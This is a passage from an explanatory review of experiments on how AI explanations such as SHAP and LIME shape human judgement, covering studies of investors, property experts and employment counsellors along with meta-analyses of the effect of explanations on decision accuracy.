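Almost four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who lent to everybody would have made more correct decisions than either group, and more than the model, which was right about 69 per cent of the time. Anything that made investors more cautious would therefore have lowered their accuracy, even if they judged borrowers just as well as before. Bauer and colleagues report another score that does not depend on how common repayment is, where 0.5 means no better than chance at telling borrowers who repay from those who don't. Investors with explanations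 scored 0.58 in the second stage and 0.52 in the third, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the other group. So the explanations made people somewhat worse at judging borrowers, but part of the lost accuracy came from general caution. All the decisions concerned a pool of just 50 borrowers, 19 of them in the most competitive category, and the effect might have been different with another 50.

Lower trust in the model doesn't seem to explain the overrides. When asked how often the predictions had been correct, investors who saw explanations guessed 71.8 per cent on average, and those who didn't guessed 70.6 per cent.

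### What property experts learned

In the second study, Bauer and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs directly, rather than inferring them from choices as they had to with the investors. They used a German property association to recruit professionals with an average of 13.8 years in the industry, and asked them to estimate the asking price per square metre of real apartments. The apartments differed in only three features: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and whether the share of Green Party voters in the district was below, at or above the city average.

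The experts first used sliders to enter how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from an average price of €9,600. They did this for four apartments and rated their confidence in each answer. They then estimated the total price of eight other apartments. One group had no help, one saw a model's price predictions, and one saw both the predictions and the SHAP values of the three features in euros. Finally, everyone used the sliders again for the original four apartments, without help.

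Experts without help changed their estimates by an average of €166, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. Those who saw only predictions changed theirs by €165, and those who saw explanations changed theirs by €299, so the explanations accounted for about €130 of the change.

To find out whether the experts had moved towards the explanations, Bauer and colleagues used a simple model of belief change:

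posterior = a × prior + (1 − a) × explanation

The prior is what the expert believed before seeing the explanation, and the posterior is what she believes afterwards. The number a is the weight she gives the prior. Suppose she thinks a high share of Green voters adds €200 per square metre, and the explanation gives +€600. If a is 0.75, her new belief is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 600, or €300. If a were 1, she would stay at €200, and if it were 0, she would adopt the explanation's €600.

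The analysis estimated the two weights separately, without requiring them to add up to 1. Among experts without help, prior beliefs had a weight of 0.78 in later beliefs, and the SHAP values, which these experts never saw, had a weight close to zero. Seeing explanations lowered the weight of the prior by 24 percentage points and raised the weight of the SHAP values by 25. Professionals learned from the explanations despite their long experience.

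Experts learned more from explanations that agreed with their prior beliefs. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's prior, which was true about half the time. The SHAP values had a weight of 0.30 when they conflicted with the prior and 0.47 when they confirmed it. Most of this difference came from beliefs that experts held with high confidence.

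| Confidence in the prior | Conflicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

When experts were confident, a confirming explanation had about three times the influence of a conflicting one. When they were unsure, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Having the same sign is a loose definition of agreement. If an expert thinks a balcony adds €50 and then sees +€900, this counts as confirmation even though she has learned that she was far off. In the appendix, Bauer and colleagues repeat the analysis with a stricter definition, which also requires the prior to be closer to the SHAP value than to zero or to the nearer end of the slider. The overall asymmetry then disappears, though confident beliefs still move more towards confirming explanations and uncertain ones move more towards conflicting ones. Only the finding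 about confident beliefs holds under both definitions, and it rests on 222 answers from at most 59 experts.

### Can it be rational to learn more from agreement?

Bauer and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as confirmation bias. They argue that a rational person, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with her. This is true if she knows how reliable the explanation is. If her belief and the explanation both have normally distributed errors of known size, the best weight for the explanation is

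1 − a = σ²(prior) / [σ²(prior) + σ²(explanation)]

where σ² is the variance, a measure of how large the errors tend to be. The formula contains only the two variances, so the distance between her belief and the explanation makes no difference.

But the experts did not know how reliable the explanations were. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that a rational person who is unsure how reliable a source is will think better of it when its reports match what she expected. The paper uses this to explain why newspapers slant the news towards their readers' beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to a model's explanations.

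Suppose an expert thinks a balcony adds €500, with a standard deviation of €300. She gives the explanation a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, with errors of the same size as her own. Otherwise its figure is uninformative and equally likely to fall anywhere from −€2,500 to +€2,500. If she knew the explanation was reliable, she would move halfway towards its figure. Since she doesn't know, she has to judge its reliability from the figure itself.

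| Explanation | Chance that it is reliable | Share of the distance she moves | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| +€800 | 79% | 39% | €618 |
| −€400 | 33% | 17% | €351 |
| +€1,400 | 33% | 17% | €649 |

A person can move a larger share of the way towards an explanation that nearly agrees with her than towards one that disagrees more, without making an error. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), an early version of the study, fits this account. It reports that people's trust in the accuracy of the predictions affected how far explanations changed their beliefs.

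The last two rows could be used to test how she weighs explanations. Both explanations are €900 from her belief, but only one has the opposite sign. If she judges reliability by distance, she should give them equal weight. If she wants to be told that a balcony raises the price, as she has always said, she should give more weight to +€1,400. Bauer and colleagues do not make this comparison in their analysis, so either process could explain their result.

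Confident experts gave confirming explanations as much weight as unsure experts did, which does suggest bias. A rational expert who is confident in her belief should move less towards any explanation, including one that agrees with her. If the standard deviation of her belief were €100 rather than €300, she would move only about 8 per cent of the way towards +€800. The evidence is limited because a rating on a five-point scale may not measure how precise someone's belief is.

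The investors' decision to give weight to agreeableness again is easier to defend. A factor that the model hardly uses can still matter to the outcome, as smoking did in the kidney disease simulation. An investor could have accepted the explanation as an accurate description of the model and still reasonably believed that agreeable people are more likely to repay.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought was right. An explanation that confirms people's views might therefore gain influence because they are less likely to look for its flaws.

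People can end up badly wrong even when they update rationally, because someone who starts with a false belief will lose trust in the sources that contradict it. Explanations of individual cases make it easier to hold on to a false belief, since the same feature can raise one prediction and lower another. Bauer and colleagues give the example of recruiters who use a model that sometimes counts being female against an applicant. Recruiters who already think women are less productive would take these cases as confirmation, while other recruiters would probably ignore them. Their beliefs could diverge further even though they had all seen the same explanations.

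A conflicting explanation can still be useful if it makes people doubt their own judgement. In two later experiments, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) let domain experts choose whether to make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI system. Experts who first saw an explanation of the system's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, left more predictions to the AI, and chose better which ones to leave. These benefits appeared mainly when the experts learned that the system's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence. Because the explanations described the whole model rather than single cases, the experts had less opportunity to pick out examples that fitted their prior beliefs.

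### From Frankfurt and Cologne to Chemnitz

At the end of the second study, each expert estimated the price of one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany, without any help. The model's training data came from Germany's seven largest property markets and did not include Chemnitz. Bauer and colleagues checked that the features that best predict prices there differ considerably from those in Frankfurt and Cologne, and they expected property professionals to know that the markets differ.

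In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had associated a high share of Green voters with about €652 more per square metre and a low share with about €613 less. Experts who had seen these values applied the same pattern to Chemnitz:

| What experts had seen | Average estimate, few Green voters | Average estimate, many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
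| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

The difference between the two kinds of district was €2,952 for experts who had seen explanations, more than twice the €1,265 that the SHAP values implied for Frankfurt and Cologne, where apartments cost much more. The experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most in the earlier stages accounted for the effect, which supports the idea that they carried a learned belief from one market to the other.

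The exact amounts are uncertain because each expert valued only one apartment in Chemnitz. If the 153 experts were split evenly across the three groups and three levels of Green support, each average in the table comes from about 17 people. The effect was significant at the usual 5 per cent level for districts with few Green voters, but only at 10 per cent for districts with many.

Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how close their estimates were to the actual prices. So the study shows that explanations from one market changed judgements in another, but not that they made those judgements worse. With so few estimates, the study could easily have missed a loss or gain in accuracy.

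### What the changed weights say about causal beliefs

Neither study measured what participants thought would happen if a feature changed. Both rewarded accurate decisions or estimates, and a reliable association is enough for those. An investor only needs to know which borrowers repay, and an expert only needs to know which apartments cost more. Someone might pay close attention to a district's Green vote when estimating prices because she thinks prosperous districts tend to vote Green, without believing that the votes affect prices.

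*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), which Bauer co-wrote, illustrates the difference between explaining a model and explaining the world with two questions from a rejected loan applicant, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The two experiments show that people apply what they learn about a model to the world, since participants changed their beliefs about real borrowers and apartments. But those beliefs may still be about what predicts an outcome rather than what causes it.

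The instructions also encouraged this step. Bauer and colleagues told investors that a red bar meant the trait "has a negative impact on the likelihood" of getting their money back. This is a statement about the borrower, although the bar describes the model. In the second study, the experts entered each feature's "individual contribution" to the price, and the explanations gave its individual contribution to the prediction, also in euros. An expert with no firm opinion about Green voters could have remembered the number from the screen and entered it. The Chemnitz estimates are better evidence of learning, because experts there entered only a total price and had no SHAP value to copy.

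The transfer to Chemnitz does not establish that the experts held a causal belief. Causes often work the same way in different places, but people also carry associations from place to place. The features that transferred are also evidence against a causal interpretation. The explanations had no detectable effect on how experts valued balconies in Chemnitz, although a balcony is a plausible cause of a higher price. The effect appeared for Green voters, who are more likely to be a sign of something else.

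Researchers could separate the two kinds of belief by asking about an intervention. For example, they could ask experts how asking prices would change if many residents of a district switched to the Green Party, with nobody moving house and nothing else about the district changing. Experts who had learned only an association would raise their estimates for apartments in Green districts but expect the switch itself to have little effect. Those who had read the SHAP value causally would expect the switch to raise prices. Researchers could then compare the answers of experts who had and had not seen explanations to tell how much of the new weight was causal.

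The same method would work for balconies, although a balcony is likely to have some causal effect. Experts could estimate how much an owner would gain by adding one. To find out whether the explanations had led them to overestimate the gain, researchers would need to know roughly how much a balcony adds, for instance from apartments whose owners had built one between two sales. A larger estimate would count as overattribution only if it exceeded what this evidence supports. If the experts had undervalued balconies before, the explanations might have made their estimates more accurate.

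## A field experiment with employment counsellors

The trial by Wan and colleagues was unusually realistic. The employment counsellors were doing their ordinary job, usually with a newly unemployed person in front of them, whereas the investors and property experts worked on tasks that researchers had set up. Wan and colleagues also found out later who had stayed out of work. The trial provides only indirect evidence about causal overattribution, because the researchers recorded the counsellors' decisions and confidence but not what they attended to or believed.

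### How the trial worked

The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. The researchers assigned whole centres at random because technical limitations prevented them from assigning counsellors individually. In three centres, 79 counsellors saw SHAP features beside the model's rating. In the other three, 77 counsellors saw the rating and the risk score without them. Job seekers went to whichever counsellor was available when they registered.

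Wan and colleagues built the model with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and trained it on past records. Eighty-nine of its ninety-five features described the job seeker, and the other six described the job centre. The tool's screens were in Portuguese, and it is probably the one that *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes at Portugal's national employment agency. Counsellors there assign people to re-skilling, help with CVs or training in job search, so a wrong rating could send this help to the wrong person.

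Each counsellor ran the model during registration. A high rating came with the six features that had raised the person's risk most, and a low rating with the six that had lowered it most. A medium rating came with three of each. Internal rules required counsellors in both groups to also look at an older model's rating. The counsellor then kept the new model's rating or replaced it with her own, and rated her confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors received no feedback on whether they had been right. The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021.

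The analysis counts a high rating as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and a medium or low rating as a prediction that the person will avoid it. A counsellor who lowers a high rating to medium therefore reverses the prediction, even if she only meant to soften it.

### Inferring a belief from a correction

Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs about college education from the decisions of those who had not seen SHAP, rather than by asking them. They used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, which reduces those of uninformative features to zero. One regression related the model's predictions to the job seekers' features. A second related those features to whether the counsellor lowered, kept or raised the rating. Each regression kept nine features.

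College education was modestly associated with a prediction of long-term unemployment. Its coefficient was 0.127, about a ninth of the 1.163 for receiving a social integration subsidy. In the regression on the counsellors' actions, it had the largest coefficients of any feature for lowering the rating (0.464) and for raising it (−0.389), while its coefficient for keeping the rating was −0.075. These coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a college education multiplied the odds of lowering a rating rather than keeping it by about 1.7 (e raised to the power 0.539). Age was the only other feature in both lists, and counsellors tended to keep the model's rating for older people, so college education was the only feature on which the counsellors and the model conflicted.

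A counsellor who lowers the model's rating doesn't necessarily think education protects people. She might think a degree slightly raises the risk, but less than the rating implies. Similarly, the 2022 paper by Wan and colleagues lists the social integration subsidy among the features that led counsellors to lower the model's rating, yet the subsidy was also the strongest sign that a counsellor's final rating would be high. Lowering some of these ratings evidently didn't mean that counsellors saw the subsidy as protective. By the logic of the 2023 paper, the subsidy could have counted as a conflict too.

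The regression also pooled all the counsellors, so the inferred belief is a group average. Some may have agreed with the model about graduates. Others may have lowered graduates' ratings because of something they learned in the interview, such as a promising application, without holding any general view about degrees.

### The loss of accuracy

The results for decisions come from 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. For cases in the centres without SHAP, Wan and colleagues worked out whether the panel would have listed college education, so they could compare similar cases with and without the panel. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in how often the counsellors' final assessments were correct, compared with cases without SHAP in which the panel would not have listed college education. The analysis adjusts for the risk score and the quarter of the year.

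| | College education not among the six | College education among the six |
|---|---|---|
| Centres without SHAP | 0 | +3.1 |
| Centres with SHAP | −3.5 | −10.8 |
| Difference | −3.5 | −13.9 |

Assessments were less accurate in the SHAP centres in both columns, but the gap was 10.4 points larger when the panel listed college education. Wan and colleagues attribute this larger gap to the conflict between the panel and the counsellors' beliefs. A difference of 13.9 points means about 14 more wrong assessments per 100 such cases.

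An earlier report on the trial, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations had a negligible effect on decision quality and slightly increased confidence. Both this and the 2023 result could be right. The six centres recorded about 45,000 registrations during the trial, so the 5,728 high ratings were probably a small part of all assessments, and a loss among them might barely change the overall average. However, the 2023 paper reports no results for medium and low ratings. If the conflict made no difference there, the result for high ratings would be more likely to be due to chance.

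### Kept ratings and overrides

Wan and colleagues then separated the ratings that counsellors kept from those they overrode. Adding the coefficients in their regressions gives the difference between centres with and without SHAP for each kind of case. For overrides with college education on the panel, for example, the difference in accuracy is −0.024 − 0.049 + 0.047 − 0.166 = −0.192, or −19.2 points.

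| College education among the six? | Counsellor's decision | Accuracy, in points | Confidence, on the scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kept | −2.4 | −0.006 |
| No | Overrode | +2.3 | +0.102 |
| Yes | Kept | −7.3 | +0.165 |
| Yes | Overrode | −19.2 | −0.058 |

The large loss among overrides does not by itself show that counsellors judged badly when they rejected the model. Randomisation made the two groups comparable before the treatment, but counsellors decided which ratings to override after seeing the panel, so the people whose ratings they overrode may have differed considerably between the groups.

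Keeping a high rating is correct exactly when the model is right, and overriding it is correct exactly when the model is wrong, so the accuracy figures in the last two rows also show what happened to the job seekers. Where counsellors kept the rating, long-term unemployment was 7.3 points lower in the SHAP centres than in the other centres, and where they overrode it, long-term unemployment was 19.2 points higher.

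This pattern would appear if counsellors were worse at choosing which ratings to override. Suppose 100 graduates have high ratings, 60 of them will become long-term unemployed, and a counsellor overrides 50 of the ratings. If she judges well, perhaps 35 of the 50 people whose ratings she keeps will become long-term unemployed, along with 25 of the others. The ratings she keeps are right 70 per cent of the time and her overrides 50 per cent. If she chooses at random, 30 people in each half will become long-term unemployed, and the figures fall to 60 and 40 per cent, although the number of overrides and the graduates' outcomes are the same.

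Two other explanations would make kept ratings in the SHAP centres right more often and overrides right less often. One is that long-term unemployment was more common in those centres. The other is that the panel made counsellors override more readily, so they began to override ratings for people with worse prospects, and those whose ratings they kept were at higher risk on average. A fall in both figures suggests instead that counsellors with SHAP were worse at telling which graduates were at risk. But the fall among kept ratings is uncertain, because it is only about twice its standard error, which is roughly 3.4 points even if every case counts as independent.

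When the panel listed college education, counsellors in the SHAP centres were more confident than counsellors elsewhere in the ratings they kept, although those ratings were right less often. They were slightly less confident in their overrides. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation reduces confusion for counsellors who keep the rating and draws attention to the conflict for those who change it. Selection could also contribute, because a counsellor who keeps a rating despite her doubts about the panel may have especially clear evidence that the person is at risk.

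### Confidence when the panel and the counsellor overlap

Wan and colleagues (2022) examined how counsellors respond when the panel lists features they already consider important. To identify these features, the researchers used LASSO to find the seven most closely related to counsellors' final ratings, including age, the subsidy and having left a job because a contract ended. They then counted how many of these seven were among the six features SHAP selected in each case. The table compares cases with at least four shared features with cases that had none.

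| Average confidence | No shared features | Four or more shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Centres without SHAP | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Centres with SHAP | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Without SHAP, confidence was 0.14 points lower when many features would have been shared. With SHAP it was 0.14 points higher, a difference of 0.28. Wan and colleagues conclude that overlap with a counsellor's beliefs raises her confidence in relative terms, which they interpret as confirmation bias. Most of the difference came from cases without overlap, where counsellors at the SHAP centres were 0.25 points less confident than the others. Where overlap was high, they were only 0.03 points more confident. The result may therefore reflect doubt caused by an unfamiliar list more than reassurance from a familiar one.

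The effect also shrank in less extreme comparisons, to 0.08 when the low-overlap group included cases with one shared feature and to 0.03 when it included cases with two.

In a second analysis, Wan and colleagues looked at the features that led counsellors to raise or lower the model's rating. When counsellors raised the rating, overlap with the features that led them to do so was associated with a relative increase of 0.27 in confidence. When they lowered it, the increase was about 0.10, and the regression result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. That result was not significant when the researchers used the exact number of shared features.

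The 2022 analysis counts a feature shared by the counsellor and the panel as overlap, even if they differ on the direction of its effect. For example, college education is on the 2022 paper's list of features that led counsellors to lower ratings. If the panel shows a degree as raising a graduate's risk and the counsellor lowers his rating, the degree counts as overlap in the 2022 analysis but as conflict in the 2023 one.

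The seven features may not reflect purely human beliefs either, because counsellors made their final ratings after seeing the model's. Five of the seven are also among the nine that the 2023 paper associates with the model's predictions. A counsellor who simply accepted most of the model's ratings would seem to consider the same features important.

Wan and colleagues call the extra confidence unwarranted, but the 2022 paper does not compare confidence with outcomes. Greater confidence would be reasonable if ratings were more often right when the counsellor and the model relied on more of the same features.

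### Six centres, not 5,728 people

The extra loss of 10.4 points in the 2023 paper has a standard error of 3.0, so it is significant at the 0.1 per cent level. This calculation depends on how independent the cases are. People who register at the same centre face the same local employers and meet the same small group of counsellors, so their cases tend to turn out alike. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need to allow for such groups depends on the experimental design. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) considers a design like this one, in which researchers randomly choose half the groups for treatment, and concludes that standard errors should allow for the groups.

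Wan and colleagues mention no adjustment of this kind and appear not to have made one. If the cases were independent and between 30 and 70 per cent of assessments were correct, the published standard errors would imply a sample of roughly 5,000 to 5,900, which is consistent with the actual sample of 5,728.

An adjustment could make a large difference because there were about 950 high ratings per centre. If just 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy lay between centres, the standard error for a simple comparison of the two groups would be about three times as large, and the loss of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. The estimate of the extra loss is less affected by differences between centres because it compares college cases with other cases in the same centres. If the counsellors at one centre were less accurate with everybody, this would cancel out. But the estimate could still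 be wrong if graduates in particular were harder to assess at some centres, for instance because a large local employer of graduates had stopped hiring.

Six centres are too few for the randomisation alone to give strong evidence, whatever the calculation. They can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if the extra loss were worse at every SHAP centre than at every other centre, that division would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising at random. Counting the equally extreme result in the opposite direction gives a p-value of 0.10. The 2022 paper by Wan and colleagues uses a randomisation test, but it draws individual observations at random rather than reassigning whole centres, so it does not reproduce how the trial assigned the treatment.

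The centres also varied greatly in size, and one accounted for 62 per cent of registrations in the group without SHAP, so the comparison depends heavily on that centre. Wan and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups of counsellors in age, education, length of service or gender, but the number of job seekers each counsellor saw per month did differ significantly (p = 0.04). This could matter if busier counsellors have less time to think about each case.

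Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centres are unlikely to explain their result for confidence, because the effect grows with the difference in overlap. Centres would have to differ in a way that happened to follow the same pattern. This argument makes a simple difference in confidence between centres unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that counsellors at some centres were more confident about the kinds of job seekers whose panels had high overlap.

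The claim about conflict also depends on a single feature, so anything unusual about how counsellors assess graduates would look like an effect of conflict. The researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with features that counsellors did not dispute, such as being over 56. If accuracy also fell when the panel listed those features, conflict would not be the reason.

### What the pandemic did to the outcomes

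Everyone in the trial registered between October 2019 and June 2020, so the year used to determine whether they became long-term unemployed always overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was trained on data from earlier years. Final assessments of high-risk cases were correct about 8 percentage points more often for people who registered in 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019. A worse labour market would have this effect if counsellors kept most of the model's high-risk ratings, because more of the people with those ratings would have stayed unemployed.

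For the same reason, this was a bad time to override a high rating. Some of the graduates whose ratings counsellors lowered might have found work within a year in a normal economy. If the panel encouraged such overrides, the pandemic would have made them look worse than they usually would. Wan and colleagues limit their conclusion about decision quality to the period of the trial.

The analysis adjusts for the quarter in which someone registered, which removes changes that affected all the centres equally. It cannot remove local differences, such as a lockdown that hit graduate jobs harder near one centre than another. Monthly appointments fell at all six centres, by 12 to 27 per cent from their pre-trial level, and the falls were similar in the two groups. That is mildly reassuring, but appointment numbers are a poor guide to which jobs were available.

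The counsellors' decisions could also have changed the outcomes. If a high rating leads to training that helps someone find a job, the rating counts as wrong even though it was useful. If a counsellor lowers the rating and the person misses out on training, the override is more likely to count as wrong. These effects exist in both groups, but they would distort the comparison if the panel changed the help people received. For example, if the six features had helped counsellors choose better support, more people would have found work and the kept ratings would have seemed less accurate.

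### Overattribution or disagreement

If the panel did make decisions worse, it could have done so in at least two ways. In Wan and colleagues' account, the surprising entry for the degree draws the counsellor's attention away from other facts about the man. The salience experiments make this plausible, but the trial did not measure attention.

A simpler account is that the counsellor disagrees with the explanation. She reads that a degree raised the man's risk, thinks this is wrong and therefore trusts the rating less. She may still consider everything else about him as carefully as before.

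People do reason this way. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI system's predictions to judge strangers' incomes or occupations. When participants disagreed with the features in an explanation, they treated this as evidence against the prediction. Some of their comments fit the attention account better. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less", and another said the interface led them to scan the colours instead of reading more of the text.

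People may also object to a feature because its use seems unfair. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants were 4.5 points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender rather than task-relevant features, but the overrides prompted by gender were no more accurate than the others. A counsellor might similarly feel that a service should not count a degree against someone, regardless of the statistics.

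Disagreement should lead counsellors to override more ratings when the panel lists college education. The 2023 paper does not report how often they did, but its regressions allow a rough calculation. If counsellors without SHAP overrode 30 per cent of the college cases, those with SHAP must have overridden about 41 per cent to produce the overall loss of 13.9 points. The two rates would be equal only if both were about 55 per cent. So overriding probably became more common unless it was already very common, although the coefficients are too uncertain for a precise estimate.

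The poorer sorting of graduates looks more like overattribution, since a counsellor who thinks about little besides the degree cannot tell graduates with good prospects from those without. But disagreement could have the same effect if counsellors differed in how much they valued a degree. Those who valued it highly might override nearly every graduate's rating when they saw the panel, while their colleagues kept nearly all of them. The decision would then depend mostly on which counsellor was available at registration, which has nothing to do with a job seeker's prospects.

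The changes in confidence do not settle the matter. A counsellor who had become convinced that the degree was decisive would presumably be confident in her override, but confidence in these overrides fell slightly. The drop could reflect disagreement, which can make someone doubt both the model and herself, or the mental effort of dealing with a conflict, which Wan and colleagues suggest as a second source of harm.

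The trial's records could help separate these accounts. The researchers know each job seeker's features and each counsellor's decision, so they could estimate how much weight counsellors gave to features other than education, as Bauer and colleagues did for the investors. If the panel diverted attention from facts such as age and time out of work, those facts should have influenced decisions about graduates in the SHAP centres less when the panel listed the degree. If counsellors merely disagreed with the model, those facts should have kept their influence on each counsellor's decisions. In the 2023 paper, Wan and colleagues estimated such weights only for counsellors who had not seen SHAP.

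Even that analysis would not show that counsellors held a causal belief, because a counsellor who lowers a graduate's rating may think only that graduates tend to find work. As with the property experts, researchers would have to ask about an intervention, such as how long the same man would be out of work if he had never gone to college.

### When the counsellor knows more than the model

A conflict can also improve decisions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that counsellors may have useful information that the model lacks, and that an organisation cannot know in advance whether conflict will help or harm. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) reports that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about people's chances of finding work.

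The Portuguese-language trial contains a hint of the same thing. In the centres without SHAP, overrides were right about 27 percentage points more often when college education would have been on the panel than when it would not. Ratings that counsellors kept were about equally accurate in both cases, so counsellors who saw only the rating seem to have been fairly good at recognising which graduates the model was wrong about. In the SHAP centres, this difference for overrides was only about 5 points.

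These figures have the same weaknesses as the other comparisons among overrides. If they are right, the counsellors' inclination to lower graduates' ratings was more than a prejudice that the panel exposed. It may have reflected knowledge of individual graduates, which counsellors used less well once the panel drew their attention to the degree itself.

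## Whether explanations help or harm judgement in other studies

Counsellors judged some high-risk cases less accurately when their screens showed SHAP features, and investors chose borrowers less accurately when they saw LIME bars. Many other researchers report that explanations help people. Some of these findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared explanations with different baselines.

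### Three comparisons

Suppose people judge loan applicants correctly 60 per cent of the time on their own, 72 per cent with a model's prediction, and 70 per cent with the prediction and an explanation. Their accuracy with the explained prediction is 10 points higher than with no aid and 2 points lower than with the prediction alone. A researcher could truthfully report either figure, but only the second measures the effect of the explanation.

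A third comparison uses a placebo explanation, such as a chart with bars of random length, which looks like a real explanation but contains no information about the model. If people were right 72 per cent of the time with the placebo, the 2-point loss would come from the content of the real explanation. If they were right 70 per cent of the time with both, the loss would come from having any chart on the screen. That result would still not rule out a causal reading, since people can also mistake a random bar for a cause.

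*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews 34 studies that measured effects on doctors' decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. Most of the 34 compared results before and after doctors received help. In one of these, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included attribution maps. If the doctors had no AI help beforehand, the 6-point gain is the combined effect of the prediction and the map, and the map may have contributed nothing.

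### The average effect

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), analyses the comparisons separately. It combines 33 experiments from 27 articles. All the experiments used tasks with right and wrong answers and compared separate groups of people. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among individuals.

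| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no aid | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, counterfactual explanations only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| The same, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
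| The same, studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If individuals' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be about 6 points and an effect of 0.09 about 1 point. So most of the benefit comes from the prediction. Attributions have the largest average effect of any type of explanation, but the types do not differ significantly.

Even the 1 point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear assignment to groups or from excluding participants afterwards, and the riskier studies reported larger benefits. Without the four studies at high risk, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The only earlier meta-analysis that Haag identifies, from 2022, covered nine articles, a third as many as Haag's, and also found a small difference that was not significant.

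A small average effect can hide large effects in particular cases. The counsellors' loss of 13.9 points was on high ratings for which the panel listed college education. If an experiment had a similar loss in a tenth of its cases and no effect in the rest, the average loss would be about 1.4 points. Most experiments have too few participants to detect a loss that small, and researchers who don't record which explanations conflicted with people's beliefs would not know which cases to check.

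To make the studies comparable, Haag also had to exclude from the average any tasks in which people estimate a number, as the property experts did, or predict what a model will do.

### Attributions against a placebo

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo in an experiment with 796 online workers. In each of ten trials, participants saw two models' price predictions for the same Airbnb listing, how far each prediction was from the true price, and a bar chart of the features that mattered most to each model. They had to choose which model would predict new listings more accurately. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from Los Angeles. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

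One group of participants saw SHAP charts, two groups saw the coefficients of a linear model (ridge regression for one, lasso for the other), and a fourth saw random numbers presented in the same way. About half the participants in each group saw models with 19 features, and the rest saw models with eight more.

| Bar chart | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
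| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random placebo charts with the larger set of features were right 60.2 per cent of the time, even though the charts held no useful information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people chose the model with the smaller error on the screen. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten trials with the larger set and five of the ten with the smaller one, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' results. The lasso group's 54.3 per cent was about 6 points lower than the placebo group's score, though without the placebo it would have looked slightly better than guessing. The ridge group did worse still.

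SHAP beat the placebo by 9.3 points with the larger set and by 3.1 points with the smaller one. This lead may partly reflect an easier choice, because the SHAP charts described different models from the regression charts, and some pairs of models were easier to tell apart than others. With 27 features, the two models behind the SHAP charts scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy on the New York listings, while the two ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 features, the ridge models were almost equally accurate, at 0.448 and 0.440.

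The charts showed between 1 and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number affected people's choices. This is somewhat reassuring about short lists, but the participants were judging models rather than deciding why a listing was expensive, so the study did not test whether people overlook causes that a chart leaves out.

In the employment service, a placebo panel would have listed six features chosen at random. If counsellors had made equally poor decisions whenever college education was among them, the harm would have come from displaying that feature rather than from SHAP's calculations about it.

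### Where explanations helped

Some of the better evidence that explanations help comes from visual inspection tasks. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave domain experts heatmaps, a form of feature attribution in which the features are parts of the image. The experts performed better with heatmaps than with the predictions of an unexplained model, so the improvement did not come only from having AI help.

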